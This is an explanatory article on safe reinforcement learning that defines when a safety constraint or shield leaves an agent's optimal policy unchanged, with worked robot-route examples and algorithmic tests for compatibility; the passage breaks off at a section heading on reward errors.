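# When a safety constraint leaves the optimal policy of a reinforcement learning problem unchanged

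## A reward, a constraint and the best policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that flies a drone, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent must follow, such as never letting a tank overflow or keeping the chance of a crash below one in a hundred. A rule lowers the reward the agent can earn if it excludes the most rewarding behaviour. Compatibility is the assumption that the most rewarding behaviour already follows the rule, so no reward is lost. Stating this assumption exactly requires a model of the agent's problem and definitions of the best behaviour and the rule.

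### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 after a delay of one step and about 3.5 after ten.

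A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies fix one action for each state. More generally a policy gives each action a probability π(a | s), and it may also take account of everything that has happened so far. Its value in state s is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

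The optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s. Its companion Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

V∗(s) = max Q∗(s, a)

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a. A policy whose value equals V∗ is optimal. Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning* that a finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy and may have many. This matters for compatibility because one optimal policy can keep the safety rule while another breaks it.

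### A short route over a ledge

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A robot has to deliver a parcel and can choose between two routes. The short route crosses a ledge and takes one step. With probability 0.9 the robot arrives and collects a reward of 10; with probability 0.1 it falls, which costs c. The long route goes round the ledge, carries no risk and delivers the same 10 one step later. Nothing further happens after a delivery or a fall, so the two actions at the start have the values

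Q∗(start, short) = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × c = 9 − 0.1c

Q∗(start, long) = 0 + γ × 10 = 10γ

and V∗(start) is the larger of the two. Take γ = 0.8, which makes the long route worth 8. If a fall costs 5, the short route is worth 8.5 and the optimal policy crosses the ledge. If a fall costs 30, the short route is worth only 6 and the optimal policy goes round.

The route example is a simplified variant of cliff walking, a textbook problem from Sutton and Barto in which an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid along the edge of a cliff. According to R Documentation's *Cliff_walking*, each step in that problem gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start, and there is no discounting. The route example has no penalty per step, so a longer route is worse only because rewards are discounted.

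In the reward function, c is the penalty for a fall, which might represent a repair bill. The designer may also want to prevent falls for reasons the reward function leaves out, such as the danger to people standing underneath. A separate constraint can address these reasons, and here it forbids the ledge.

### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a rule that divides policies into those that obey it, called compliant policies, and those that do not. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write problems with numerical constraints as maximising the value of a policy π subject to f(π) ≤ 0, where f measures how far π exceeds the rule's limit. They review seven versions of f, which differ in what they count, whether they count it over a whole run or at each step, and whether the limit must hold on average or with certainty. Rules written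 in a formal language are somewhat separate from these. Knowing four kinds of constraint is enough for most purposes.

| Kind of constraint | Condition on a policy π | Compliant policies in the route example |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter an unsafe state | The probability of ever reaching such a state is 0 | Always take the long route |
| Bounded probability of failure | The probability of ever reaching such a state is at most p | Take the short route with probability at most 10p |
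| Budget for expected cost | E[ k(s₀, a₀) + γ k(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ d, where k is a cost separate from the reward | With an expected cost of 0.1 for choosing the ledge: take the short route with probability at most 10d |
| Temporal-logic rule | Every run satisfies a formula, such as "at every step, not fallen" | Always take the long route |

The choice of constraint changes which policy is best. Suppose again that γ = 0.8 and c = 5, and that the designer caps the probability of a fall at 5 per cent. A robot that always takes the same route must go round, for a value of 8. A robot that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin falls with probability 0.05, which meets the cap, and earns 8.25 on average. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's general result that a finite MDP with expected-cost budgets has an optimal policy that ignores the past but may have to randomise. *Probabilistic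 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) caps the probability of failure instead, and it allows policies that depend on the past because there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the present state when the reward is discounted and the risk of failure is not.

A budget on the expected number of visits to unsafe states and a cap on the probability of visiting them can sound alike but rule out different policies. The expected number of visits is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a cap on the probability with a stricter but more tractable budget. Suppose a policy enters a forbidden zone once in a hundred runs and then stays there for a hundred steps. It satisfies a 5 per cent cap on the probability of entry, but its expected number of steps in the zone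 is 1, twenty times a budget of 0.05. If it is the only optimal policy, the cap leaves the best achievable return unchanged, while the budget lowers it. An assumption that safety is compatible with optimality therefore has to specify the exact constraint, because "the agent is safe" could refer to either one.

A limit on an average can also be met when a single run is disastrous, because uneventful runs offset it. In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a robot arm's motors break the first time the torque goes too high, so the torque limit has to hold at every step.

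Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, each setting of the valve has to last at least three seconds. With G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step", half of the wear rule reads

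G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

that is, whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two seconds more. Whether the agent may open the valve thus depends on when it last closed it, as well as on the water level.

### Shields

A constraint only specifies which policies are acceptable. A shield enforces the constraint while the agent acts, by permitting only some actions in each state or after each history. Alshiekh and colleagues took the idea from work on verifying reactive systems and applied it to learning agents.

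*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a shield for a rule that something must never happen. The procedure starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does, until there are no more states to add. The shield then permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent out of the set. For the water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even when the tank is still a safe distance from overflowing, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

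A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions to pick from. After the choice, it checks the chosen action and, if the rule forbids it, substitutes a permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first version preemptive and the second post-posed; later authors write pre-shield and post-shield. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Such an agent may keep choosing the ledge without ever moving onto it, so one has to judge compliance by the actions the robot carries out.

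*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's intended choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and returns the choice to execute. The shield allows a policy if it never alters any of that policy's choices. The paper also shows how to convert a shield that substitutes actions into one that offers a list of permitted choices, by listing the choices the original would leave unchanged. The reverse conversion passes listed choices through and replaces all others with safe actions. If every substitute is itself a permitted choice, the same behaviour can be executed under both versions, so compatibility does not depend on which one the designer uses.

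Whether the optimal policy changes can also depend on whether the constraint is enforced by a shield. For rules that something must never happen, a shield can allow exactly the policies that the constraint allows. Heck and colleagues restate a theorem by Alshiekh's team that a single shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. For a cap strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of failure, Heck and colleagues prove that some MDPs have no such shield. In their counterexample, the agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the cap is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails with probability 0.5, which is within the cap, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent has reached. If it allows the fatal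 action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the cap.

Suppose the largest reward requires the fatal action in the right room, and the designer's shield has allocated the whole risk allowance to the left room. The cap on risk still permits the best policy, but the shield blocks it, so a compatibility claim would be true of the cap and false of the shield.

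### What the constraint costs and what the method finds

With these definitions the cost of safety becomes a number. The loss of a constraint is

V∗(start) − the highest value that compliant policies can reach from the start.

A best safe policy is a compliant policy with the highest value among compliant policies. In the route example with γ = 0.8 and c = 5, the best safe policy goes round the ledge and the loss is 8.5 − 8 = 0.5. With c = 30, the loss is 0.

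Papers on safe reinforcement learning often address the different question of whether a method finds the best safe policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe their shield as "optimality-preserving" and show that finding an optimal policy among the safe ones reduces to an ordinary search for an optimal policy inside the shield. This result leaves open how much reward is lost by imposing the constraint. A method with this guarantee would send the robot round the ledge in both versions of the example, and in one of them the robot would give up half a unit of reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses the phrase differently. Its shield preserves optimality "w.r.t. safety" because it never removes the actions that are best for safety, but it may remove those that are best for reward. The meaning of "preserves optimality" in a theorem therefore depends on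 the set of policies over which the maximum is taken. The theorem bears on compatibility only if that set includes all policies, compliant or not.

A shield with minimum interference can also change the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield disables an action only if the action could lead to a violation. A shield that closes the ledge to the robot meets this condition, since crossing risks a fall, but it lowers the best achievable reward by 0.5 when c = 5.

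Experiments mix the two questions as well. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that has to deliver a package between buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5 per cent. The drone was trained without a shield and with shields that tolerated a risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps. Under the shield that tolerated no risk, the drone flew all the way round the building and ended with a lower reward, much as the robot does when the long route is the worse one. But the drones whose shields tolerated some risk earned more than the drone with no shield. No constraint can raise the best attainable value, because the compliant policies are a subset of all policies. If all the drones were trained on the same reward, the unshielded one had not found its optimum. Learning curves like these compare what learners reached in the time they had,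 so they don't establish whether the loss in optimal value is zero.

Assuming a loss of zero is attractive because it keeps the task of writing the safety rule separate from the task of defining good performance. Alshiekh and colleagues recommend shields partly because they separate safety and correctness from convergence and optimality, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the safety specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. An engineer can thus write the safety rule without looking at the reward. As the ledge example shows, a rule written this way can still affect the optimal value. Under compatibility, though, V∗ remains the right standard after the rule takes effect, and a designer can add the rule without redoing the analysis of good performance. How much of an existing analysis still holds depends on whether the designer assumes that at least one optimal policy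 is compliant (weak compatibility) or that all of them are (strong compatibility).

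## Weak and strong compatibility

Weak and strong compatibility are working labels, since research on safe reinforcement learning has no settled terms for these two conditions. Several papers state conditions close to them in different words.

### Definitions

Let s₀ be the start state and V(π) the value of policy π from s₀. Let V∗ be the supremum of V(π) over all policies, which is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. Let O be the set of optimal policies and C the set of compliant policies.

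| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strong compatibility | O ≠ ∅ and O ⊆ C | There is an optimal policy, and all optimal policies comply |
| Weak compatibility | O ∩ C ≠ ∅ | At least one optimal policy complies |
| Compatibility in the limit | sup { V(π) : π in C } = V∗ | Compliant policies come as close to V∗ as one likes |

Strong compatibility implies weak compatibility, because a non-empty set of optimal policies that lies inside C has a member in C. Weak compatibility implies compatibility in the limit, because some compliant policy then attains V∗. Neither converse holds. For example, if a compliant and a non-compliant policy are both optimal, the problem is weakly but not strongly compatible.

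The route example with γ = 0.8 and c = 5 illustrates the second case. The ledge is worth 8.5 and the long route 8, and a robot that always crosses the ledge falls with probability exactly 0.1. If the rule requires this probability to be strictly below 0.1, a robot that crosses 99 times in 100 complies and earns 8.495 on average. Compliant policies can get arbitrarily close to 8.5, but none reaches it. The loss is therefore zero, even though the optimal policy breaks the rule.

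A loss of zero is therefore equivalent to compatibility in the limit, and it implies weak compatibility only if a best safe policy exists. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define the two values whose difference is the loss, one as a supremum over all policies and the other as a supremum over safe policies. They set the second to minus infinity if there are no safe policies, and they warn that in general neither supremum need be attained. For the rule that an agent must never enter an unsafe state, they show that a best safe policy exists in their finite model with discounted rewards, provided that some policy is safe. Rules about what must happen eventually are harder to handle, so *Follow the STARs* (2025) guarantees a reward within ε of the original policy's.

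If there is only one optimal policy, weak and strong compatibility coincide, because both require that policy to comply. But uniqueness is a demanding assumption. If two actions tie for best in a state that the agent reaches, every way of randomising between them is also optimal.

### Three versions of the route example

Suppose the rule forbids the ledge. Changing the discount factor γ and the cost of a fall c gives all three outcomes.

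| γ | c | Value of the ledge | Value of the long route | Optimal policies | Compatibility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | Long route only | Strong | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | Either route, or any randomisation between them | Weak only | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9 | 8 | Ledge only | Neither | 1 |

With c = 0, a fall has no penalty beyond the missed delivery. In the middle row, the two routes have equal value, so either is optimal. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will cross the ledge if the programmer listed the ledge first, and it will then fall in one run out of ten.

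The routes tie only when 9 − 0.1c = 10γ, or c = 90 − 100γ, and the rule is then weakly but not strongly compatible. For a larger c it is strongly compatible, and for a smaller c it lowers the best achievable reward. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.899 with c = 0, the ledge becomes the only optimal route, and following the rule loses 0.01. That loss hardly matters to someone who has imposed the rule, but the change matters a lot to someone relying on the robot to go round by itself, because the optimal policy now always crosses. Ties that come from symmetry, such as two mirror-image corridors, are less fragile because a change in γ affects both corridors equally.

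### What each condition permits

Under weak compatibility, a designer can restrict the search to compliant policies and still find one with value V∗. The best policies in the restricted problem are exactly those in O ∩ C, so every solution of the restricted problem also solves the original one. But a solver that ignores the rule may return an optimal policy outside C, so weak compatibility justifies adding a shield but not removing one.

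Under strong compatibility, O ∩ C equals O. The rule removes no optimal policy, so any exact optimiser complies without a shield. A near-optimal policy can still break the rule. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, a robot that crosses the ledge five times in a hundred earns 8.95 on average, 0.05 below the optimum, yet violates a rule that forbids the ledge altogether.

Both conditions concern the constraint, and a shield may be stricter than the constraint it enforces. Let K be the highest value that compliant policies can reach and S the highest value that the shield permits. The full price of the shield splits into two parts:

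V∗ − S = (V∗ − K) + (K − S).

Weak compatibility makes the first bracket zero. The second depends on how the designer built the shield. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the first bracket is zero and the second is large. A system switches between an untrusted controller, which earns 1 at each step, and a safety controller, which earns nothing. The untrusted controller moves the system from state A to state B and from B back to A. The safety controller keeps the system in A, but from B it leads to the unsafe state. Always using the untrusted controller is safe and earns 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with γ = 0.9. No other behaviour earns as much, so the safety rule is strongly compatible with the reward.

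However, a common shield design lets the untrusted controller act only if the safety controller could take over at the next step. Since the safety controller fails from B, this design never lets the system leave A. The shield, rather than the rule, causes the entire drop in reward from 10 to 0.

Theorems about shields usually concern the second bracket. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) considers an environment whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. It calls a shield (ε, γ)-optimal if, for every safe policy, the shield permits a policy that earns at most ε less, whatever the true probabilities within those ranges.

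Their shield relies on an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from each state. If the bound is exact, the shield loses nothing relative to safe policies. If it is loose, they prove that the shortfall is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where Z is the largest size of a single reward and

ε = (largest error of the bound) / (largest error + allowed risk − bound at the start).

For instance, with an allowed risk of 0.05, a bound of 0.001 at the start and an error of at most 0.001 anywhere, ε is 0.02. With Z = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 0.4, in a problem where values can reach 10. To conclude that the shield lowers the value by at most 0.4 compared with no rule at all, one must also assume that the constraint itself does not lower the optimal value.

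*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) also compares constrained policies with each other. It shows that a policy trained and deployed behind a safety filter reaches the same asymptotic performance as one whose training takes the constraints into account.

Under a cap on the probability of failure, some environments have no safe shield that permits every safe policy, but a shield only has to permit one optimal policy to preserve the optimal return. Suppose an optimal policy π∗ complies with the cap. The designer can build a shield that permits the choices of π∗ and, as soon as the agent proposes anything else, switches permanently to the actions with the lowest risk of failure. From the switch onwards, the risk is no higher than it would have been under π∗, so the shield keeps the total risk within the cap and never overrides π∗. Under strong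 compatibility, the shield can permit every optimal action, because a policy that combines optimal actions is itself optimal and therefore compliant.

However, the designer has to know which choices to protect. Heck and colleagues describe shields that start out very strict and then add choices from a log one at a time, as long as the result stays safe. They note that adding less useful choices early can prevent better ones from being added later.

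### Similar conditions under other names

Heck and colleagues also use "strong" and "weak", but for properties of a shield that are unrelated to reward. Strong safety means that every policy is safe once the shield has corrected it, and strong permissiveness means that the shield never alters a safe policy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) already uses the term *reward compatibility* for how well a reward function fits an expert's behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer the reward function from that behaviour.

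The assumption closest to strong compatibility comes from *Safety Through Permissibility* by Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024). They call an action non-permissible if it can never lead to an optimal solution, and they want every unsafe action to be non-permissible. To ensure this, they assume that an unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. They argue that in a deterministic environment, such an action can't be part of an optimal policy.

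The argument needs one more condition. Suppose each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, the goal is ten steps away, and an unsafe action gives a reward of −2 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the safe path has a return of −10 and the unsafe action has a return of −2, so the optimal policy is to take the unsafe action immediately. Both parts of the assumption hold, but the conclusion is false. The conclusion holds if the ordinary rewards are never negative and the agent always has a safe way to continue.

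Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, calls a restriction on a learning agent "optimality-preserving" if the agent can still try every action in every state except the goal. This is meant to let the agent learn the Q∗ of the unconstrained problem. The condition neither implies weak compatibility nor follows from it, as small variations on Chen's example show. An agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. If every step carries the same penalty, the best paths take three steps right and three down, in any order.

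Chen considers the rule that the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. This rule isn't optimality-preserving in Chen's sense, because the agent can never move right along the top row. But the path that alternates down and right obeys the rule and is as short as any other, so the rule is weakly compatible.

Another of Chen's rules forbids the agent from moving right twice in a row. If the grid is shrunk to two rows, Chen's condition holds because the agent can still try every action everywhere. It can separate two moves to the right by bumping into the edge, which leaves it where it was. A best path takes four steps, three to the right and one down, so at least two of the moves to the right must be consecutive. The shortest path that follows the rule takes five steps, so weak compatibility fails.

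### Combining constraints

Designers usually impose more than one safety rule, and strong compatibility lets them check each rule separately. If every optimal policy obeys the first rule and every optimal policy obeys the second, then every optimal policy obeys both (O ⊆ C₁ and O ⊆ C₂ imply O ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂). The same holds for any number of rules.

A strongly compatible rule can also be combined with a weakly compatible one, and the pair will be at least weakly compatible. Some optimal policy obeys the weakly compatible rule, and it also obeys the strongly compatible rule because all optimal policies do.

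Two rules that are each weakly compatible can conflict when combined. In the route example with γ = 0.9 and c = 0, both routes are worth 9. Suppose one rule forbids the ledge and another forbids the long route. Each rule alone leaves a route worth 9, but together they leave the robot no way to deliver the parcel if these are the only routes. If a third route, through a storeroom, delivers the parcel one step later than the long route, it is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the two rules together have a loss of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9.

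Checking the rules in pairs isn't enough either. If three routes tie for optimal and three rules each forbid a different one, any two rules leave one optimal route open, but all three together leave none. Adding the rules one at a time works if each is checked against the problem with the earlier rules in force. After the first rule, the remaining optimal policies are those in O ∩ C₁, and the second rule must leave at least one of these.

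Compatibility in the limit is the easiest kind to lose when constraints are combined, because adding even a strongly compatible constraint can destroy it. In the earlier example with γ = 0.8 and c = 5, always crossing the ledge is the only optimal policy, and the probability of a fall must be strictly below 0.1. Suppose we add a rule that the robot may not choose its route at random. This rule is strongly compatible because the optimal policy doesn't randomise. But the compliant policies that came close to 8.5 all relied on occasionally taking the long route. With both rules in force, the robot must always take the long route, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5.

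Shields combine in much the same way as constraints. Heck and colleagues consider shields that guard against the same bad states and replace any blocked choice with the safest actions available. They show that one can combine two such shields into one that permits a choice exactly if both originals do. The combined shield therefore leaves a policy unchanged only if both originals would, so the results for constraints carry over. Since each shield always permits the safest actions, the agent always has a permitted choice. Shields for different rules don't guarantee this, as the ledge and the ward illustrate. A designer might instead permit a choice if either shield does. Doing so can only widen the set of permitted policies, so it preserves compatibility, but the result may be unsafe even if both shields were safe.

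### From the start state and from every state

All the definitions so far require the condition to hold only from s₀. A stricter version requires it to hold from every state in which the agent can still obey the rule. States where no policy can comply, such as those in which a robot has already fallen, must be excluded because including them would make every rule against falling incompatible.

A shield can satisfy one version of compatibility but not the other. The route example shows this when it includes the storeroom, with γ = 0.9 and c = 10. From the storeroom, delivering the parcel is worth 9 by the front corridor and 8.1 by the back corridor, which takes one step longer. Both corridors are safe. The shield correctly blocks the ledge, but an error in its map makes it block the front corridor too.

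| Starting point | Best value without the shield | Best value with the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 (long route) | 9 (long route) | Strong compatibility |
| Storeroom | 9 (front corridor) | 8.1 (back corridor) | Not even weak; loss 0.9 |

From the start state, going through the storeroom is worth at most 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so no optimal policy goes there and the error in the map does not reduce the return. But if someone carries the robot into the storeroom, or the next delivery begins there, the error reduces the return by 0.9. Compatibility from the start state must therefore be rechecked whenever the start state changes.

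For a rule that the agent must never enter an unsafe state, strong compatibility at the start extends to every state that an optimal policy can reach. Suppose it failed in such a state, so that some optimal way of continuing from there broke the rule. Following the optimal policy to that state and then switching to that continuation would be an optimal policy from the start that breaks the rule, which strong compatibility excludes. Errors that block too much are therefore harmless from the start state only in places that optimal policies avoid.

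Wrongly admitting unsafe choices can be harmless too. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) considers a controller that has to stay as close to a given policy as safety allows, while the constraint itself is learned. The learned constraint has to include the best safe choices and exclude any unsafe choices that are closer to the given policy. It can wrongly admit any other unsafe choice, because none is closer to the given policy than the best safe choices. An agent that explores by trying actions at random could still pick one of these unsafe choices.

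A cap on the probability of failure behaves differently, because the risk from a later state can be much higher than the risk from the start. Suppose a locked door diverts the robot into a yard with probability 0.1, the optimal way out of the yard carries a 20 per cent risk of a fall, and the rest of the trip is safe. The risk from the start is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, which is within a cap of 5 per cent. But an optimal policy can lead the robot into the yard, where the risk is 20 per cent, four times the cap. A shield that applies the 5 per cent cap to the risk from every state would block the optimal way out.

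Osogami and Morimura study this kind of inconsistency between initial states. They show that in some problems, an agent that keeps switching to the latest optimal policy is guaranteed to incur a larger total cost than it would under other policies. They also give conditions on the objective and the constraints that prevent this.

The robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the difficulty in the yard by tracking how much of the allowed risk is left. At each step the agent divides its remaining allowance among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the average over those states doesn't exceed that allowance. With an allowance of 0.05, the robot could reserve 0.2 for the yard and 0.03 for the other outcome, since the average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.047. The shield then still allows the optimal way out of the yard.

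## How to check compatibility when the environment is known

In a finite problem with discounted rewards, a designer who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities can calculate whether each kind of compatibility holds. The designer represents the shield as a list of permitted actions for each state, and a policy complies if it takes only permitted actions in the states it can reach. A rule against entering unsafe states can be written this way by leaving the list for every unsafe state empty. A rule about the past can also be written this way if the state includes whatever the rule refers to, such as the water tank's valve setting and the time since it last changed.

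### Loss as a sum of action gaps

The action gap is the value an agent loses by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

gap(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a).

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a is optimal in s. The performance-difference identity, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), turns these single losses into the total loss of a policy π:

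V∗(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ gap(s₀, a₀) + γ gap(s₁, a₁) + γ² gap(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average is over runs of π.

The identity comes from summing γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ V∗(sₜ₊₁) − V∗(sₜ) ] over all steps t of one run. The value that each step adds for the next state cancels against the value that the next step subtracts. Only the discounted rewards and −V∗(s₀) remain, so the average of the sum is V^π(s₀) − V∗(s₀). That average is also minus the expected discounted sum of the gaps, because for a given state and action the bracket averages Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) − V∗(sₜ), which is minus the gap. The cancellation does not require V∗ to be the optimal value, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) states the identity with an arbitrary function of the state instead.

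A discounted sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. So a policy is optimal from s₀ exactly when it takes only optimal actions in every state it can reach. Both tests below use this fact.

### The test for weak compatibility

1. Compute Q∗ and mark the optimal actions in each state.
2. Of these, keep the ones the shield permits.
3. Delete every state that has no action left.
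4. Delete every action that has any chance of leading to a deleted state.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The shield is weakly compatible with the reward exactly when the start state survives.

Suppose the initial state survives. Every surviving state has at least one surviving action, which is optimal, permitted and certain to lead to a surviving state. A policy that takes only such actions never leaves the surviving states. It satisfies the constraint because all its actions are permitted, and it is optimal because all its gaps are zero.

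Now suppose that some policy π is optimal and compliant, and let R be the set of states it can reach from the start. In each state in R, π takes an optimal, permitted action whose possible outcomes all lie in R. The procedure can't delete that action until it has deleted one of those outcomes, so no state in R can be the first of them to be deleted. The procedure therefore keeps every state in R, including the start.

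Steps 3 to 5 are the same backward calculation used to build a shield against unsafe states. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a version called Prop-U. The compatibility test amounts to removing every action that is forbidden or suboptimal, then running Prop-U with the states that have no actions left counted as failures.

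### An example with five states

A robot again has to deliver a parcel for a reward of 10, and γ = 0.9. From the start it can go through a yard or along a corridor. The corridor leads to the door. The yard leads to the door or to a ledge, depending on which gate happens to be open. From the ledge the robot can climb down to the door or jump straight to the customer. The jump always works, but the rule forbids it because people stand underneath. A delivery ends the run.

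| State | Action | Outcome | Q∗ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the yard | Yard | 8.1 | 0 |
| Start | Take the corridor | Corridor | 8.1 | 0 |
| Yard | Cross | Ledge or door, probability 0.5 each | 9 | 0 |
| Corridor | Go on | Door | 9 | 0 |
| Ledge | Jump (forbidden) | Delivery, reward 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ledge | Climb down | Door | 9 | 1 |
| Door | Enter | Delivery, reward 10 | 10 | 0 |

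The only optimal action on the ledge is the forbidden jump, so the procedure removes the ledge. Crossing the yard might lead to the ledge, so the procedure removes that action, and then the yard, which has no optimal action left. At the start, the action leading to the yard is removed but the one leading to the corridor remains, and the procedure stops. The rule is weakly compatible because the start was not removed.

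Requiring every state to keep a permitted optimal action is too strict. It would reject this rule because of the ledge, which a compliant robot never has to visit. Checking only the start state can miss a failure. If the corridor is closed, taking the yard is still a permitted optimal action at the start, but the deletions now reach the start, so weak compatibility fails. The robot then has a probability of 0.5 of climbing down two steps into the run, where the gap is 1, so by the identity the loss is 0.9² × 0.5 × 1 = 0.405.

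Some rules limit a running total, and for these the deletions can travel a long way. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, consider a rule that no run may ever cause more than Δ units of damage. They add the remaining allowance to the state and compute, for each action, the smallest allowance k∗ that makes it safe:

k∗(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ 1 if the step to s′ can cause damage, otherwise 0, plus min over a′ of k∗(s′, a′) ].

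The shield then permits action a whenever the remaining allowance is at least k∗(s, a). In their smallest example, going left brings a reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With discounted rewards and no limit on damage, the best policy always goes left. When the allowance is 0, left is forbidden, so the test deletes that state. It then deletes the state with an allowance of 1, because going left from there leads to the deleted state, and so on up to the start, however large Δ is. The designer doesn't have to compute Q∗ again for the enlarged problem, because the allowance doesn't affect the agent's rewards or movements.

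### The test for strong compatibility

The check starts from s₀ and follows every optimal action to every state it can lead to, then does the same from those states until no new ones appear. The shield is strongly compatible exactly when it forbids none of these actions.

If the search finds no forbidden optimal action, every optimal policy complies, because optimal policies take only optimal actions and so never leave the states the search has covered. If the search finds one, a chain of optimal actions can bring the agent to it. A policy that follows this chain, takes the forbidden action and acts optimally everywhere else is optimal but breaks the rule. An optimal policy always exists in a finite discounted problem, so the part of the definition that requires one needs no check.

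In the five-state problem, the search reaches the ledge through the yard and finds the jump, so the rule is not strongly compatible. Suppose instead that the jump damages the parcel and yields only 8. Climbing down is then the best action on the ledge, and the yard route has a value of 0.9² × 9.5 = 7.695, less than the corridor's 8.1. The search now visits only the start, the corridor and the door, so the rule is strongly compatible.

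### When the weak test fails narrowly

Suppose the weak test fails, but every state keeps a permitted action whose gap is at most ε. A policy that takes these actions has a discounted sum of gaps of at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, so

loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

States that the policy never enters don't have to meet the condition.

No better general bound exists, because the loss is exactly ε/(1 − γ) when an agent stays in one state forever, its best action gives a reward of 1 per step, and its best permitted action gives 1 − ε. But the bound can be too loose to be useful when large gaps are rare. In the five-state problem with the corridor closed, ε is 1 and the bound is 10, which is more than the task's optimal return, while the true loss is 0.405. If a run can include at most n steps with a gap, nε is also a bound, and here it equals 1. The best method is to solve the problem again with only the permitted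 actions and subtract the new optimal return from the original one.

The bound can also be used to work out how large a gap to allow. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5 if each state keeps a permitted action with a gap of at most 0.05. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, use similar arithmetic for systems that offer doctors several treatments at each stage, where the outcome has to be nearly optimal whichever ones the doctor picks. Their "conservative" list includes a treatment only if it would still be good enough when all later choices use up the whole tolerance. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, explain why it is not enough to list every action whose Q∗ is within the tolerance. Q∗ assumes optimal choices from the next step on, but the doctor may choose a slightly worse treatment every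 time.

An agent that optimises within the shield needs only one good permitted action in each state. If the agent might pick any permitted action, every one must have a small gap.

### Errors in the reward

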